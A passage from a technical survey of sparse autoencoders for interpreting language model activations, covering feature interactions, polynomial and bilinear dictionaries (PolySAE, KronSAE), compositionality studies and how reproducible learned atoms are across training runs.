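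The frequency cutoff also excludes most of the correction atoms of interest. If two independent features are each active on 5% of tokens, their product is active on 0.25%, or about 160 tokens, which is below the first cutoff. At 1% each, it is active on six or seven tokens. The absence of violations is therefore weak evidence about whether the dictionary contains rare correction atoms, and even weaker evidence about whether features interact in GPT-2.

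The condition did fail when Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers.

| Layer | Share of variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Violations were more common in earlier layers. At layer 10, only three pairs failed the test even though the SAE reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess would, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that a dictionary fits.

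Eighteen of the 22 violations at layer 6 involve the same parent atom. At layer 8, this atom is active on 6% to 38% of the tokens at each of the first 40 positions in a text, but at layer 6 it is active on all of them. Other atoms that respond only to early tokens are therefore active at layer 6 only when it is. These "hierarchies" arise because one atom is active almost everywhere, so they need not correspond to any hierarchy in the network.

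The SAE also had pairwise violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, but none on English Wikipedia. An atom that responds to foreign words in English text was active so often on French text that an atom for words like "as" never fired without it. In code, an atom for stray spaces was active on nearly all indentation. On English text, these child atoms were usually active without their parents. The condition is therefore more useful for warning that a dictionary is being used on unfamiliar data than for discovering how features relate.

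### Experiments with known features

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment described earlier with pairs of "x" and "y" features. In the version where both strengths were always equal, only one of five SAEs found any true features. A co-author later agreed with a commenter that the combinations were the real features of that dataset.

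In a further version, Anders and colleagues trained the SAEs on data where 75% of inputs contained a single feature and the rest contained a pair. More SAEs found the true features, but many still learned combinations, even when the features' strengths were independent. The L1 penalty can't fully explain this, since by the earlier calculation it favors the true features when single-feature inputs are this common. Training therefore seems to have stopped at solutions worse than the true features. Penalizing similarity between atoms didn't help, because the four combinations lie at the same angles to each other as the four true features. Anders and colleagues expect the problem to shrink with more features per set, since each pair then becomes rare, but they did not test this.

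If features only added, the atoms active at a noun such as "shovel" should stay active at the same noun in "yellow shovel". One can at least check this in natural text, as Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) did in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. On synthetic additive data, sufficiently wide SAEs came close to keeping all the noun's atoms active. In language models, adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of them.

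Composed atoms would produce this result, because an atom for "yellow shovel" can replace a more general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, since SAEs designed to reduce it lost atoms at similar rates. They also consider overlap between atom directions too weak an explanation. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost atoms had been active at an earlier layer, so the network may have already finished processing some of this information. Adding "yellow" also changes the word before the noun and shifts the noun's position, so atoms that track either would switch off even if features combined only by addition.

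## Dictionaries with interaction terms

An additive dictionary must either use extra atoms to represent an interaction or leave it in the reconstruction error. Several recent methods build multiplication into the dictionary instead. PolySAE multiplies codes in its decoder, KronSAE multiplies intermediate values in its encoder, and bilinear autoencoders multiply the entries of the activation itself.

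### How PolySAE multiplies features

PolySAE keeps the usual SAE encoder, with its linear readouts. The decoder first projects the code $\hat z$, which has 16,384 entries, onto a shorter vector $p=U^\top\hat z$. For GPT-2 small, $p$ has 768 entries, as many as the activation. The reconstruction is

$$\hat x=b+C_1p+\lambda_2C_2\,p_{1:64}^{2}+\lambda_3C_3\,p_{1:64}^{3}.$$

Here $p_{1:64}$ is the first 64 entries of $p$, and the powers apply to each entry separately. Training determines the matrices $U$ and $C_k$ and the numbers $\lambda_k$. When $\lambda_2=\lambda_3=0$, this is an ordinary SAE with dictionary $D=C_1U^\top$.

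Each entry of $p$ is a weighted sum of codes, so squaring it produces products of codes. In the notation of the pair model, the interaction vector for features $i$ and $j$ is

$$b_{ij}=2\lambda_2\sum_{r=1}^{64}u_{ir}u_{jr}\,c_r,$$

where $u_{ir}$ is an entry of $U$ and $c_r$ is column $r$ of $C_2$. A separate vector for each of the 134 million pairs would take about 100 billion numbers. PolySAE adds fewer than 700,000 for pairs and triples together, about 3% of the SAE's size. In return, all the pair vectors lie in the same 64-dimensional subspace.

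The interaction vectors also depend on the atoms. In all the experiments of Koromilas and colleagues, $p$ has as many entries as the activation, so $C_1$ is a square matrix. If it is invertible, the sum $D\hat z$ determines $p$, and with it every product term. The decoder then has the form

$$\hat x=b+g(D\hat z).$$

It adds up the atoms as an SAE does and then applies a single polynomial map $g$ to the sum. Two codes with the same sum therefore have the same product terms, even if different atoms are active.

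### What excludes rotated features

As with other polynomial decoders, limiting the degree doesn't exclude linear mixtures of the features. For example, on the saddle $x=(z_1,z_2,z_1z_2)$, the same map $g$ works for both the multiplying pair and the rotated pair. It sends the sum $(y_1,y_2,0)$ to $(y_1,y_2,y_1y_2)$. PolySAE can compute the product $y_1y_2$ from squares, because $4y_1y_2=(y_1+y_2)^2-(y_1-y_2)^2$.

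Koromilas and colleagues require the columns of $U$ to be orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length 1, and restore this property after every training step. They argue that it "removes rotational ambiguity". But it doesn't exclude rotated features. Let $\hat z=Q\hat w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. In terms of the new codes $\hat w$, the projection matrix is $Q^\top U$, and

$$(Q^\top U)^\top(Q^\top U)=U^\top QQ^\top U=U^\top U=I.$$

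The rotated features also satisfy the constraint and give the same reconstruction. Doubling one code and halving its row of $U$ is harmless but usually violates the constraint. Orthonormality can remove some redundancy in how the decoder stores its interactions, but this is a different problem from identifying the features.

Requiring nonnegative codes doesn't exclude the rotated pair either. The quantity $v=(z_1-z_2)/2$ is often negative, but a dictionary can represent it with two opposite atoms, one for positive values and one for negative values. The products are still correct because they depend only on the sum.

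The linear encoder can compute $u$ and $v$ as easily as $z_1$ and $z_2$, since all four are linear functions of the saddle activation. It does exclude some nonlinear alternatives, such as the earlier example $w_2=z_2-z_1^2$. That example gave an exact second-degree decoder for two features that only add, but no linear readout of $z_1d_1+z_2d_2$ can produce the $z_1^2$ term.

In other cases the encoder favors the wrong description. For example, when "coffee" acts as a gain on "star", linear readouts return $z_1$ and $z_2(1+z_1)$, the codes of the exact additive description. Recovering $z_2$ would require dividing by $1+z_1$, which the encoder can't do. A PolySAE with an interaction strength of zero would therefore fit this example perfectly, even though the features interact.

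The remaining constraint is sparsity, which favors the original pair over the rotated one here too. If $g$ were known and invertible, one could undo it and apply the additive theorems to $D\hat z$, and exact codes with 64 active atoms could then be unique in as few as 128 dimensions. But PolySAE also has to learn $g$, and as in the gain example, different choices of $g$ can fit the same activations with equally sparse codes.

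Koromilas and colleagues don't report how well PolySAEs from different seeds agree, and no follow-up appears to have measured it.

### Composed atoms are still cheaper

PolySAE should in principle represent "Starbucks" with its parts and a product, without an atom for the whole. But if the dictionary also contains a composed atom along $d_1+d_2$, activating it with strength 1 gives the same sum as activating "coffee" and "star" with strength 1 each. The map $g$ therefore adds the same interaction, and the reconstruction is identical with one active atom instead of two.

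With the product term, the true pair in the earlier on/off example no longer needs a correction atom, so its average number of active atoms falls from 0.1025 to 0.1000. The alternative with the composed atom still averages 0.0975, so the product term only halves that alternative's advantage.

Product terms can make composed atoms more flexible. When both strengths rise from 1 to 2, the saddle activation changes from $(1,1,1)$ to $(2,2,4)$. A PolySAE's composed atom can fit both activations, unlike any single atom of an additive dictionary, because $g$ quadruples the third coordinate when the code doubles. Inputs in which the two strengths vary separately still require more than one atom.

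### Reconstruction and probing

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs and ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Every autoencoder had 16,384 latents and a sparsity level of 64. For each language model, they used three sparsity methods, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the last of which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. At the reported precision, PolySAE had a higher squared error than the matching SAE in seven of the 12 comparisons, a lower one in three and the same in two. Replacing the original activations with either type's reconstructions preserved the language models' predictions about equally well.

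A PolySAE with $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set to zero can reproduce any ordinary SAE, so its lowest possible error is no higher than an ordinary SAE's. The higher errors must come from training. The near-tie may arise because interactions contribute little to the activations, because the ordinary SAEs represent them with composed atoms, or because training doesn't find the right products. Reconstruction error doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

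The larger difference was in probing, which tests how well atoms predict labels such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. With a single atom per label, PolySAE's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 8 percentage points higher. Koromilas and colleagues also report how much each method gains from using five atoms. Combining the two sets of numbers gives the following advantages for PolySAE, averaged over the three sparsity methods:

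| Language model | Advantage with one atom (points) | Advantage with five atoms (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.3 | 0.3 |

On GPT-2 small, much of PolySAE's advantage seems to come from concentrating information in one atom, because ordinary SAEs catch up when several atoms are used. On Gemma, the largest model, the advantage with five atoms almost disappears, and the ordinary TopK SAE is 7 points ahead of its PolySAE counterpart. Layers and training data also differed between models, so the trend may not be due to size.

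It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the products. In an ablation on GPT-2 small, making the columns of $U$ orthonormal raised the probing F1 from 75.0 to 77.9, although the squared error rose slightly, from 0.53 to 0.55. The decoder's parameterization can therefore improve probing without improving the fit. Every version in that ablation had product terms, so the ablation doesn't isolate their effect. A fairer control would keep the shared projection and the orthonormality but set the products to zero.

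PolySAE also had larger Wasserstein distances between the activations of different classes, often by a factor of 2 to 10. This distance measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. It doubles when all codes double, so the comparison is informative only if the codes have similar scales.

### Tests of the interaction terms

Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the products merely reflect which features occur together. They compared the strength of each pair's interaction with how often the two features are active at the same token and found a correlation of 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, they used the covariance of the codes in place of interaction strength and found a correlation of 0.82.

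The comparison is less informative than it looks. The covariance of two codes is

$$\mathbb E[\hat z_i\hat z_j]-\mathbb E[\hat z_i]\,\mathbb E[\hat z_j],$$

and the first term equals the frequency of co-occurrence times the average product of the strengths when both are active. A high correlation is therefore almost built in. Interaction strength is a property of the decoder's weights, with no such factor, and random weights would also be nearly uncorrelated with co-occurrence. The result shows that frequent pairs don't automatically get strong interactions. It is not evidence that strong interactions represent compound meanings.

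Koromilas and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to rate the interactions. They gave it the words that most activate each feature and sentences in which both features are active, and it rated how well the sentences match the concept that the two features suggest together. Among the 10,000 most active features, 292,361 pairs had a non-negligible interaction strength. Of the 70,000 pairs that were scored, 8,550 (12%) received more than 0.9 out of 1.

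The prompt doesn't describe what the interaction vector adds to the activation, so a sentence about coffee at Starbucks could score highly even if the two features combined only additively. Rating pairs with negligible interaction strength in the same way would give a baseline. Without one, the 8,550 pairs are examples of interpretable co-occurrence, and Koromilas and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they call them additional compositional concepts.

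Some of the examples suggest that products can be useful. At "train" in "weight train", a feature for trains and rail is active together with one for diet and fitness. The product of the two could remove the railway meaning from the reconstruction when the topic is fitness. Confirming this would require examining the direction of the interaction vector.

The steering experiment comes closer to a causal test, but it doesn't use the interaction vectors. For each of 27 compound concepts, Koromilas and colleagues added a multiple of $d_i+d_j$ to the activations at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They tried 12 prompts per concept and recorded the rank of a target word among the predicted next tokens. PolySAE directions improved the rank in 230 of 324 cases and worsened it in three. When results were averaged over each concept's prompts, PolySAE directions beat those from an ordinary SAE for 21 of the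 27 concepts. With the features for "Canada" and "oil", for instance, the model named the Keystone XL pipeline when steered with PolySAE directions and the Trans Mountain pipeline when steered with the ordinary SAE's.

These results concern the first-order atoms. If the meaning of "Keystone" were mainly in the interaction vector, adding only $d_i+d_j$ should not have produced it, unless later layers combined the two features. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that sums of atoms already carry compound meanings. A test of the product terms would compare steering with $d_i+d_j$ to steering with $d_i+d_j+b_{ij}$, using vectors of the same length.

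### Products in the encoder

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces KronSAE, which multiplies earlier in the process. Its encoder computes two short lists of intermediate values within each of many groups. Each pair of values $(s,t)$, one from each list, produces a code of $\sqrt{st}$ if both are positive and zero otherwise. TopK then selects the largest codes, and the decoder is an ordinary additive dictionary with one atom per pair.

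Because of the square root, the code doubles when both values double, whereas the product in the pair model quadruples. KronSAE therefore works more like a logical AND than like multiplication. Its dictionary also contains only combinations, with no atom for either value on its own, so it can't represent "coffee" and "star" separately and then add a correction for the two together.

In a KronSAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B, Kurochkin and colleagues found that the combinations were much more interpretable than the 8,192 intermediate values behind them. The intermediate values often responded to several unrelated things. They seem to be a compact way to compute the codes rather than the parts that make up the compound concepts. KronSAEs also tended to have less absorption than ordinary TopK autoencoders, with a similar rate of feature splitting.

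The encoder cannot set the codes within a group independently. Suppose one list contained "red" and "blue" and the other "circle" and "square". An activation for a red circle and a blue square would make all four values positive, so the codes for "red square" and "blue circle" would be positive too. If the four values were equal, all four codes would be equal, and TopK would not reliably select the correct two. A dictionary with a separate readout for each atom avoids this problem.

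### Bilinear autoencoders

In a bilinear autoencoder, each latent is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of activation entries:

$$q_i=x^\top W_ix.$$

If $W_i=ww^\top$ for some direction $w$, the latent is $(w\cdot x)^2$, which measures how far the activation extends along $w$, ignoring the sign. More complicated matrices respond to more complicated shapes. For example, if $W_i=w_1w_1^\top+w_2w_2^\top$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the latent is $(w_1\cdot x)^2+(w_2\cdot x)^2$, which has the same value everywhere on a circle centered at the origin in their plane. One latent can therefore respond to every day of the week if the days lie on such a circle, while an ordinary SAE tends to divide them among several atoms.

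The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix $xx^\top$, which contains the product of every pair of activation entries, rather than $x$ itself. The reconstruction is the sum $\sum_iq_iW_i$. For 1,024 dimensions, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, but training can compute the error without writing them all out. Since $x$ and $-x$ give the same matrix, the latents can't distinguish them.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compare three assumptions about the matrices $W_i$:

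- Atomic latents each use a single product of two linear readouts, ideally the square of one.
- Composite latents each combine a small number of such products.
- Quadratic latents can combine any number of the available products.

On Qwen 3.5 0.8B, quadratic latents gave the lowest reconstruction error and atomic latents the highest, as expected, because the less restricted classes contain the more restricted ones. About five dimensions captured most composite latents well. Some composite latents showed clusters or curves when plotted. One latent separated "for" in "for example" from other uses of the word.

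None of this requires features that multiply. If $x=z_1d_1+z_2d_2$, the table of products contains the term

$$z_1z_2\big(d_1d_2^\top+d_2d_1^\top\big),$$

although the features only add. A bilinear autoencoder has to account for such terms in every activation with more than one active feature. Its products describe the geometry of activations, and they would be there with or without an interaction vector $b_{12}$.

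The strictest version, in which every latent is the square of a single readout, can't even represent additive features exactly. Suppose $xx^\top=\sum_iq_iw_iw_i^\top$ with nonnegative $q_i$. For any vector $v$ perpendicular to $x$, multiplying both sides by $v$ from the left and the right gives

$$0=\sum_iq_i(w_i\cdot v)^2.$$

No term can be negative, so all of them are zero, which means every active $w_i$ must be parallel to $x$. An exact dictionary would need a separate atom for every direction an activation can point in. Dooms and colleagues present their assumptions as working hypotheses, not claims about networks. Their autoencoders only approximate the table.

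### The same subspace with different latents

Researchers can compare two training runs of a bilinear autoencoder from the weights alone. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) measured how similar two autoencoders are as complete maps from input to reconstruction. Autoencoders that differed only in their random seed were more than 99% similar.

Individual latents agreed less. When Dooms and Gauderis varied the sparsity penalty and matched the latents of each pair of autoencoders as well as possible, the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6. Because latents overlap, an autoencoder compared with itself scores only 0.65 to 0.8 on this measure, so the similarity is closer to the maximum than it appears. They don't report this latent-by-latent comparison for different seeds.

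In the 2026 experiments, agreement between autoencoders with similar sparsity penalties was above 90% for the subspace that their latents span, but only 15% to 50% for individual latents. Between autoencoders with different assumptions about the $W_i$, overall agreement remained high, but agreement on individual latents was even lower. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studies a similar pattern in ordinary SAEs, where unstable atoms can lie within reproducible subspaces.

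Linear algebra explains much of the gap. With unrestricted matrices and no sparsity penalty, training a bilinear autoencoder amounts to principal component analysis of the product tables. The data then determine which subspace the latents span, but any rotation of the latents within that subspace gives the same reconstruction. Two runs that solve this problem well should therefore agree closely on the subspace, whatever features the network uses. Only the sparsity penalty and the restrictions on $W_i$ can select particular latents.

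Dooms and Gauderis argue that agreement on the latents as a whole matters more than agreement on individual latents, since any combination of latents is another quadratic form that one can analyze in the same way. This argument is reasonable for questions about the subspace, such as whether the days of the week lie on a circle, but it doesn't help someone who wants to label a latent and treat it as a unit of the network's computation.

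### Compound meanings in activations

Whether dictionaries need interaction terms depends on how activations represent combinations, and some evidence favors addition. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) predicted the embeddings of 8,956 compound words, such as "bookstore", from those of their parts. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, here a single word. For models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, the sum of the two parts' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the compound's embedding. A linear regression on both parts reached 0.87. In tests on the Mistral model, invented compounds such as "zoodough" gave almost the same results as real ones.

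Multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry gave similarities near zero. This barely tests the pair model, which adds to the individual contributions a term that scales with the product of the two strengths and can point in any direction. A small neural network also did worse than linear regression, but its last hidden layer had only 128 neurons, so its predictions could vary in at most 128 dimensions, far fewer than the embeddings have. Even a similarity of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the compound's squared length unexplained, so there could still be substantial interactions.

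The answer also seems to vary between language models. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a linear map can align the sum of the vectors for two pieces of a word with the vector for the whole word. This worked for Aya and Gemma 2 when the models processed the pieces separately. For Llama, it worked only when both pieces appeared in the same context, which let the model combine information from them before the addition.

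A multiplicative account of composition goes back to Paul Smolensky's work on tensor products in 1990. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts it as a hypothesis about neural networks and presents evidence that it approximates their representations. In this account, an activation is a sum of products of "fillers" and "roles":

$$x=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i.$$

For "the dog chased the cat", one product would bind "dog" to the subject role and another would bind "cat" to the object role. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the list of products of each entry of one vector with each entry of the other. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear readout can recover the filler of each role.

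However, each binding is a fixed vector, so an additive dictionary with one atom for "dog as subject" and another for "dog as object" fits familiar sentences just as well as the tensor product. For 1,000 fillers and 10 roles, the additive dictionary needs 10,000 atoms, while the tensor product needs only 1,010 vectors. The tensor product also predicts the vector for a binding that never occurred in the data, which the additive dictionary doesn't.

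More direct evidence of non-additive structure comes from words that belong to more than one grammatical class. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied 78 words, such as "walk", that occur as both nouns and verbs. For each word $i$ and class $c$, they averaged the activations over many contexts and divided the average into four parts:

$$M_{ic}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_c+\gamma_{ic}.$$

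Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is what the word's uses have in common, $\beta_c$ is what the class has in common, and $\gamma_{ic}$ is what remains after the best additive description. If turning a noun into a verb shifted every word's activation by the same vector, $\gamma_{ic}$ would be zero.

In the deepest layers of six language models, $\gamma$ accounted for 10% to 24% of the squared length of the three varying parts. For nouns used as subjects or objects, the share was 5% to 9%. The share was close to zero at the embedding layer and grew with depth. Houghton and colleagues split the occurrences of each word in two and counted only what both halves had in common, to rule out chance differences between contexts.

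For nouns and verbs, only 11% to 24% of the squared length of $\gamma$ lay in the space spanned by the word and class vectors, so changing the strengths of those vectors could not have accounted for the rest. The term $\gamma$ also carried information about the class. Even with the shared class direction removed, classifiers trained separately for each word could distinguish its noun uses from its verb uses with 90% and 94% accuracy in the two largest models.

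A product of a "walk" feature and a "verb" feature would explain these results, but so would extra features that are only added together. The noun "walk" may activate a feature for routes or outings, and the verb may activate one for bodily movement. The two uses would then differ in a way specific to "walk", even if the network only added features. The experiment therefore shows that labels for words and classes don't combine additively, but not that the network multiplies features.

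Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled the interaction. In some of these languages, the word, class and context contributed separately to the score of each next token, so there was no interaction. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, still sometimes developed an interaction in their hidden layer. An interaction in the activations therefore need not come from one in the data, although its median share in these networks was only about 0.6% at the largest width, far below the values in language models.

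In the language models, $\gamma$ made up 2% to 8% of the total variation between tokens, most of which was specific to the context. Dorrell's GPT-2 dictionary left 14% of the variance unexplained on the layer it was trained on. An additive dictionary could therefore miss an interaction of this size completely and still have a typical reconstruction error.

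## How far dictionaries agree from one training run to the next

A dictionary can miss an interaction and still have low reconstruction error, so researchers need other checks. One is to train a second dictionary from a different seed and compare the two, since two runs that both recover the true features must agree. Measured agreement ranges from almost none to almost perfect, depending on the data, the training method and the metric.

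### Matching atoms and codes

Two runs list their atoms in different orders, so the atoms must be paired before they can be compared, usually by cosine similarity. Many-to-one matching pairs each atom with the most similar atom in the other dictionary, even if several atoms share the same match. One-to-one matching gives every atom a different match, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. If one run has two nearly identical "coffee" atoms and the other has one, many-to-one matching counts both as found, while one-to-one matching pairs one of them with a leftover atom.

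Studies then report either the average cosine of the pairs or the share of pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7, which is an angle of about 46°. This threshold is far above chance, since among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given atom has a cosine of only about 0.14. The average is ambiguous, however, because a value of 0.8 could mean either that every atom has turned by 37° or that 80% of the atoms are identical and the rest are perpendicular to their partners.

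To compare codes, one runs both SAEs on the same activation and uses the matching to line up their atoms. If $S$ and $S'$ are the two supports after matching, their overlap is

$$\frac{|S\cap S'|}{|S\cup S'|}.$$

With 40 active atoms per run, an overlap of 0.4 means that about 23 atoms are active in both runs. Two random sets of 40 atoms from a dictionary of 4,096 would share fewer than one atom on average. The overlap counts weak and strong atoms equally, so a tiny change in a coefficient can lower it by replacing the 40th-strongest atom with the 41st.

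### Shared and unstable atoms

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They matched encoder directions and decoder directions between runs separately, and counted an atom as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The share of atoms that met this test was 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 atoms on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with 32,768 atoms on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

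Comparing a run with more of the others turned up counterparts for more of its atoms, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of a run's atoms still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Some of these atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The atom it was matched with in another run, at a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words.

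For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and 64 active at a time. They counted an atom as reappearing in another run if that run contained an atom whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 runs. They call an atom stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The unstable share fell with longer training but leveled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

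The table shows some of their results for other sparsity rules on the same layer. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels.

| Sparsity rule | Average active atoms | Variance explained | Unstable atoms | Stable atoms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
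| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |

Among the TopK autoencoders, allowing more active atoms improved the fit but made the dictionary less reproducible. Paulo and Belrose also found that dictionaries overlapped less when more atoms were active. The L1 autoencoders were by far the most stable but fitted the activations worst.

### Why the headline figures differ

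Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency between runs should be a standard test for SAEs. Without consistency, researchers have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch, and others can't replicate a finding about a particular atom. For TopK autoencoders with 16,384 atoms on Pythia-160M, they report an average cosine of 0.80 after one-to-one matching. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, because an average gives partial credit to every pair, while Paulo and Belrose required the encoder directions to match too. Their dictionary was also twice as large and came from a different part of the network. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement among several they tried.

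Using one-to-one instead of many-to-one matching makes little difference by comparison. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm, the new set of matched atoms had an overlap of 0.978 with the original set. The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable atoms at layer 4 of GPT-2 fell from 21.9% to 8.8% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 atoms, while at layer 7 of Pythia-160M the share rose from 6.2% to 46.8%.

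How often an atom is active also affects its stability. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for atoms active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for those active more than about 27,000 times. A dictionary with many rare atoms therefore gets a lower score. This may explain why Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The L1 dictionary that Song and colleagues trained had many atoms that were almost never active. Such atoms receive little training, so they may stay close to their random starting directions. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose also suggested that differing numbers of dead atoms explain part of the conflict, but nobody seems to have settled it.

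A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard if matched atoms are supposed to be interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares what two atoms contribute to the activations. Let $c$ be the cosine between the atoms, $\rho$ the cosine between their coefficients across all inputs, and $r$ the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. The squared difference between the two contributions, relative to the squared size of the first, is then

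$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

For given $c$ and $\rho$, this is smallest at $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. With $c=0.7$, it is at least 0.51, even if both atoms are active on the same inputs in the same proportions.

In two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, Li compared the effect on the output of removing an atom with the effect of removing its match from another training run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions. Many matched atoms therefore have similar effects, but similar directions alone don't guarantee this.

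### Reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms were less important to the network than stable ones. Because unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable atoms, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms, or about 1.6 times as many activations by these averages. Removing the unstable atoms still affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable atoms often mentioned word fragments, such as "Tro" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for stable atoms.

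Individual unstable atoms rarely reappear, but the subspace they span does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable atoms captured nearly as much of another run's unstable atoms as that run's own main directions did. However, these subspaces are large. Their effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable atoms. Two subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance, and all runs used the same activations, so the result supports the existence of a shared subspace more than any particular account of what it contains.

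To see how such a pattern could arise, Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features. Eighty had random directions, and the other 20 lay in the same plane. Each activation was the sum of eight feature directions. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 random features almost perfectly in every run, but atoms for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

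The spark condition fails in this example because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. An SAE can therefore rebuild the same vector in the plane from different sets of atoms. But each feature was either off or on at strength 1, so the data still contained information about the features that the autoencoders had not used. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs where exactly one unstable atom was active and subtracted the contributions of the stable atoms. The remaining vectors formed clusters around the 20 true directions, and the cluster centers were much closer to those directions than the unstable atoms they replaced. This repair relied on knowing that there were 20 such features.

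The features in this test only add, so atoms can be unstable without interactions. Interactions can also produce a reproducible subspace with unstable atoms. As the subspace argument for products showed, the data may determine the space spanned by $d_1$, $d_2$ and $b_{12}$ but not the direction of the third atom.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the dictionary size instead of the seed to test whether SAEs converge on a unique, complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They used eight L1 autoencoders on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 atoms.

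One way to compare dictionaries is to move atoms from a larger one into a smaller one. If an atom adds information that the smaller dictionary lacks, the reconstruction improves. If it duplicates information already there, the reconstruction gets worse, because the SAE then adds the same content twice. Of the 1,536 atoms in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding atoms of this kind usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

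Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a larger dictionary, treating each atom as an activation. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 atoms and used four on average to rebuild each original atom. It split an atom for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled atoms from smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original atom from five options 73% of the time.

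This supports the prediction that large dictionaries contain composed atoms, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the original atoms. Interactions could account for some of the rest. If a composed atom pointed along $d_1+d_2+b_{12}$, with three perpendicular vectors of equal length, the two feature directions would account for two thirds of its squared length and the interaction for one third. But the unexplained 45% could equally come from using so few atoms, or from content specific to the original atom. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and recommend choosing one to suit the task.

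Song and colleagues show that dictionary size also affects why runs disagree. On synthetic data with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 atoms matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched each other with only 0.77. Each run contained nearly all the true features, and its surplus atoms differed from those of other runs. With 80 atoms for 800 true features, the average cosine was 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs. Low agreement can therefore come from surplus atoms as well as from missing features.

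### Near-perfect agreement on synthetic data

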